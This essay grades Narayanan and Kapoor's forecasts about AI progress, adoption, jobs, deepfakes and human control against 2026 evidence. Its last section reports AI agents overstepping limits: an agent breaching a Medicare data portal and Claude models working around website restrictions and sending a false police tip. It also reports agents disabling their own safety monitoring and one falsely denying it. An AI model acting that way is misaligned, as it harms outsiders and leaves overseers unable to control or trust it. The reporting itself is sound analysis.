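Narayanan and Kapoor had already written about the limits of progress in two newsletter posts in 2024. In "AI scaling myths", published in June, they argued that developers were running short of high-quality training data and that commercial pressure favoured smaller models. They saw virtually no chance that scaling alone (training bigger models on more data) would lead to artificial general intelligence. They did not say when scaling would end.

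In their December post, "Is AI progress slowing down?", Narayanan and Kapoor thought it premature to declare the end of model scaling, despite reports that larger training runs were giving disappointing results. They did not forecast a slowdown, and they expected rapid short-term gains from a newer method that gives a model more computing time to work on each answer. They expected this mainly in fields with clear right answers, such as coding and mathematics, and doubted that the gains would carry over to other work.

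Progress then sped up. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model raised the record from about five hours to about twelve, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She cautioned that the twelve-hour estimate was very noisy, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the later figure of 27 hours suggests she was right to revise her view.

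The December forecast has **held**, on evidence up to November 2026. The gains were largest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can use reinforcement learning there, in which a model practises on a task and is rewarded for success. Results were weaker on METR's judgment tasks, where a computer can't check the answer, as predicted. The claim about scaling alone is **too vague to score**. Developers changed their training methods while also using far more computing power, so nobody can say what scaling alone would have achieved. But the June post gave readers little reason to expect such rapid progress, and anyone who took it to mean that progress was about to stall was badly misled.

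### Mathematics and creativity

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess, at "relatively few" real-world cognitive tasks. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models "seem to be nowhere close to" the "eureka moments" behind great scientific discoveries, in which someone finds a surprising connection between seemingly unrelated problems. He allowed for a few counterexamples in narrow domains, such as the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and called his explanations hypotheses.

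Three months later AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n statements, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether any combination of true and false statements satisfies every condition. Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ steps, so each added statement doubles the work. Better methods existed, but their exponents still grew in proportion to n. The hypothesis was that no method could avoid this.

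OpenAI released a computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, with no human input. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis, so their conclusions lost that support. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

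This was one of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when no year saw more than four. Mentions measure attention rather than difficulty, but many capable people have usually tried and failed to solve problems that get this much attention.

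The same analysis found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This suggests that AI's success does not come mainly from searching quickly for counterexamples, which takes more patience than insight.

Narayanan's defence would be that AI is much better at tasks whose answers can be checked, and that a computer can check a proof line by line. This explains why AI succeeded in mathematics first, and METR's useless AI-designed evaluations suggest that progress is slower where checking is hard. But in the same talk he called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". Finding a proof is no less creative because the proof is easy to check. If a person had refuted the hypothesis, nobody would have called the work uncreative just because a computer could confirm the result.

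The exemption may also be narrowing. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that AI has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the company chose moments when they had made mistakes.

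The July 2026 claim has **failed**, on evidence up to early December. Narayanan applied it to great feats of scientific invention in general, and a third of the most-discussed open problems in mathematics is far more than a few exceptions in a narrow domain. The claim would have fared better if he had limited it to fields where nobody can readily check the answer.

The 2025 claim that AI leaves people behind in "relatively few" fields is **too vague to score**, because it gives no number and two fields would still count as few. Mathematics and code optimisation are now strong candidates. In April 2026, a Claude model made a small training program about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

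### The automation of AI research

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor thought the automation of AI development was more likely to increase gradually than to arrive in "a singular, discontinuous moment when recursive self-improvement is achieved".

Google DeepMind's evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When its model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

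A few weeks later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI was helping to build its successors, which is compatible with gradual automation. Still, his claim is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant speed-up in the October report, which is the better evidence because it contains measurements.

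METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the old one.

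Both numbers are uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

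The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then became more doubtful. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) also cites an OpenAI survey that asked researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, which he calculates is equivalent to researchers working only about 1.3 times as fast.

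Others see the start of the break that Narayanan and Kapoor thought unlikely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's estimate to forecast that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. These forecasts extrapolate from about a year of data at one company.

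The prediction has **held**, on evidence up to 29 November 2026. Automation has grown quickly, but it has come through a series of better models, and people still choose the goals. In an Anthropic experiment in April, AI agents closed 97% of a performance gap on an open safety problem, where two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

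At one company, AI's share of the code rose from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months, so it is generous to call the change gradual. But Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted gradual change only with a single decisive moment, so their prediction could still be correct even if AI took over all AI research by the end of 2027, as long as it did so in steps.

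## Which of their predictions about adoption, jobs and safety have held?

The 2025 essay argued that products, habits and institutions set the pace of social change, so rapid progress in AI capabilities doesn't contradict it. The argument rests on claims about how people and firms use AI, and some of those claims can now be checked against surveys and company disclosures.

### How many people use AI, and how much

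In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI adoption "is slower than popular accounts would suggest". Their main evidence was the August 2024 survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have repeated the survey regularly since. In August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. It was used for 5.3% of work hours and saved 2.1%.

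The share of users and the share of hours differ so much because most users spend little of their week with AI:

share of all work hours = share of workers who use AI × share of their own hours in which they use it

If users work average hours, AI use in 5.3% of all work hours means that they use it for about 13% of their own hours, or roughly five hours in a 40-hour week. They save about two hours each. The typical user is below these averages. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults, found that 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week and account for over half of all the hours saved. Most workers (55%) do not use AI regularly.

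The trend is less clear. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* originally reported that 39.4% of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but the economists have since raised that estimate to 45%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), so growth since then has been slower than the original figure suggests. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of work hours spent using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% between roughly the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The share then dipped to 5.3% in August. The initial 4.1% is above the range in the essay, so early use was probably somewhat heavier than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

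Surveys of firms vary even more, mostly because they count different things. The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that the Bureau's latest figure is 25.0% of US establishments, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. The figure was 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Older, much lower figures aren't comparable, because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 and now asks about "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI.

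The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses pay for AI. But Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that this figure comes from businesses whose payments the company Ramp can see. He also reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere, though 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Only 37% reported any effect on operating profit, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*.

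*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup's finding that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

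Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that adoption is slower than it looks has **held**, on evidence up to December 2026. They also wrote that, depending on the measure, generative AI might have spread much more slowly than the personal computer. That claim is **too vague to score**. Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the personal computer took, but they had already objected that a computer cost far more to adopt and that hours of use matter too.

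Their larger claim, that diffusion takes "decades, not years", is **untested**. Projecting from growth up to mid-2026, the share of work hours assisted by AI would reach half in about 35 years if it kept rising by the same number of points each year, or in about eight if it kept rising by the same percentage. Two years of survey data are not enough to tell which path it is on. The survey researchers have found that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which is one reason to expect faster growth.

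### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks". They thought testing would take years because developers could not safely learn from mistakes in such work. They had seen the effects of too little testing in Epic's sepsis tool, a hospital product.

Breast cancer screening fits the prediction. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%.

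But some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, so a better sign of benefit is a fall in the number of cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers have to wait until the next screening is due to count these cancers, even with a better model.

Hurricane forecasting does not fit the pattern, because mistakes there can cost lives, yet the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. It ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September,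 the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days.

The difference is how easily AI can be tested. Forecasters can run a new model beside the old ones and find out within days which was right, without exposing anyone to its errors. The people running a screening program can't learn whether AI saves lives without using it on patients. If this is the right explanation, Narayanan and Kapoor put too much weight on how much is at stake and too little on how easily people can check the results. They could reply that the center's human forecasters still make the decisions, so the center has adopted AI to advise them rather than replace them.

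Their prediction does better across the wider economy. The St. Louis Fed economists found that medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI at a rate of 16.8%, compared with the 61% predicted by a common measure of what AI could do in their jobs. AI is also used less than predicted for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy and compliance, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter most. AI use is higher among health care and social assistance businesses (27.6%) than among all businesses (24.6%). This seems to count against the prediction, but the health care figure includes any clinic that uses AI only for its marketing.

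The prediction has **held**, on evidence up to November 2026. It was about what usually happens, so an exception like hurricane forecasting doesn't disprove it, though other tasks may turn out to be just as easy to test.

### Jobs

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's benefit to professionals was "more about augmentation than substitution". Narayanan argued this more fully in *What will be left for us to work on?*, using the example of software, which he divided into three layers of work. Engineers first decide what to build, which means understanding customers and planning. They then write and debug the code. Finally they deliver it, which includes testing it, maintaining it, fitting it into a customer's systems and understanding it well enough to be accountable for it. He argued that AI speeds up only the middle layer, about a third of the work, and that the other two may even be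 growing.

Under this argument, job losses are limited but still possible. If engineers become 1.5 times as productive, the most his estimate allows, a company can produce the same software with two-thirds of the staff. Employment stays level only if demand for software rises by half. Narayanan expects demand to grow, and calls the opposite assumption the "lump-of-labor fallacy", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Cash machines made it cheaper to open bank branches, so banks hired more tellers. The number of radiologists has grown since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that they would almost disappear. But in both cases people kept the parts of the job that the machine couldn't do, so the reasoning won't apply if AI also learns to decide and deliver.

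In a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms said AI had not affected their headcount in the previous six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

Layoff announcements are a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Narayanan said that in every case he and his colleagues examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. The monthly figures give his view some support. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, although AI had not become less capable.

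But companies can also shrink by not hiring, which layoff counts don't include. The evidence here is less favorable to Narayanan. Unemployment is now higher among young tech workers than among tech workers as a whole. A Stanford study from August 2026 found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations was about 19% below its expected level, according to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. Goldman also sees weaker employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service. Wilkins (2026) reports, in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, that Goldman described the effects in August as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" but by late October also saw them in finance and telecommunications.

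Call centers may be an early case of real job decline. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. The Philippine industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its trade association.

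Narayanan has contradicted himself about translators. The 2025 essay listed them among the few occupations with "substantial job losses". In July 2026 he told an audience that translators' employment had stayed more or less stable, although AI had come close to human quality nearly a decade earlier, and he cited this as evidence that automation need not destroy jobs. He did not explain the change, but perhaps freelancers lost work while official employment held steady.

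The claim about augmentation has **held** for the economy as a whole, on evidence up to December 2026, but it may not hold through a recession. Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers and finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to make such layoffs (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November. The essay's more distinctive prediction, that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, is **untested** because none of these surveys measures it.

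### Election deepfakes

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that realistic fake videos and recordings would mislead voters on a large scale. That December, Narayanan and Kapoor responded with a post titled "We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation is not an AI Problem". The cases came from *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. Narayanan and Kapoor examined what the AI was used for in each case, and estimated what content similar to the deceptive examples would have cost to make without AI.

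Narayanan and Kapoor found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to protect themselves from government reprisals. In the other 39, an editor or voice actor could have produced something similar for a few hundred dollars at most. They concluded that misinformation succeeds because people want to believe it, and that making it cheaper to produce changes little.

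The study is good evidence that the known fakes of 2024 did not depend on AI. It is weaker evidence about their effect, because it didn't measure whether the fakes changed anyone's vote, and a database of known cases leaves out undetected fakes. The price of a single video also matters less if the danger comes from thousands of them, or from chatbots that argue with voters one at a time.

The US midterms of November 2026 were an obvious next test of the general claim that political misinformation is not an AI problem, since far better tools were available. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it was assessing AI as a campaign issue, alongside candidates' arguments about jobs and data centers, so its judgment doesn't show whether fakes misled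 anyone. The claim is **untested** on evidence up to November 2026.

### Human control and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled systems would be "too error prone to make business sense". They also expected any system without common sense to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones.

In 2026 the leading AI companies disclosed a series of failures. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely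 unacceptable".

OpenAI then described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation for it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar behaviour by Claude on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, and the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

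These cases count heavily against the prediction about early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor assumed that people would decide when a system gets access to something important, but the Medicare agent acted without being granted access. Some of Claude's actions took place during evaluations, which are supposed to test a system without causing harm. Agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring showed the kind of lapse in common sense that early tests were meant to catch.

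On evidence up to October 2026, the prediction has **failed** as worded, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "any system" of this kind would fail the earlier tests. They could fairly defend their broader view by answering that the harm was small, that the companies found the problems, and that engineers learn to build safer systems from failures like these.

The same evidence gives a **mixed** result for the prediction about market forces. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a costly step that suggests companies have reasons to keep control. But those reasons were not enough to prevent the incidents at two companies with more expertise than almost any customer. Much of the harm fell on outsiders, such as a government health service and a police force. The essay explains that markets neglect safety when companies can pass the cost of accidents to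 others, and recommends regulation for such cases.

None of this settles whether catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, one that may turn out to be zero. The incidents prove that agents sometimes act against their makers' wishes, which Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted in the essay. They do not show an agent seeking power for its own purposes, and most of them could have come from an agent pursuing its task too persistently.

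The small scale of the harm also does not show that the risk is zero. These agents had little power, and the people most worried about misalignment expect a dangerous system to behave well until it has more. The false denial is the most troubling detail, because people can correct a system's mistakes only if they can find out about them. But a single unexplained denial could be deliberate, or it could be an ordinary error in how the agent reported its work. The claim that the risk is speculative is therefore **untested**, on evidence up to October 2026. Settling it would take a better understanding of why agents do such things, which OpenAI has said it does not yet have.
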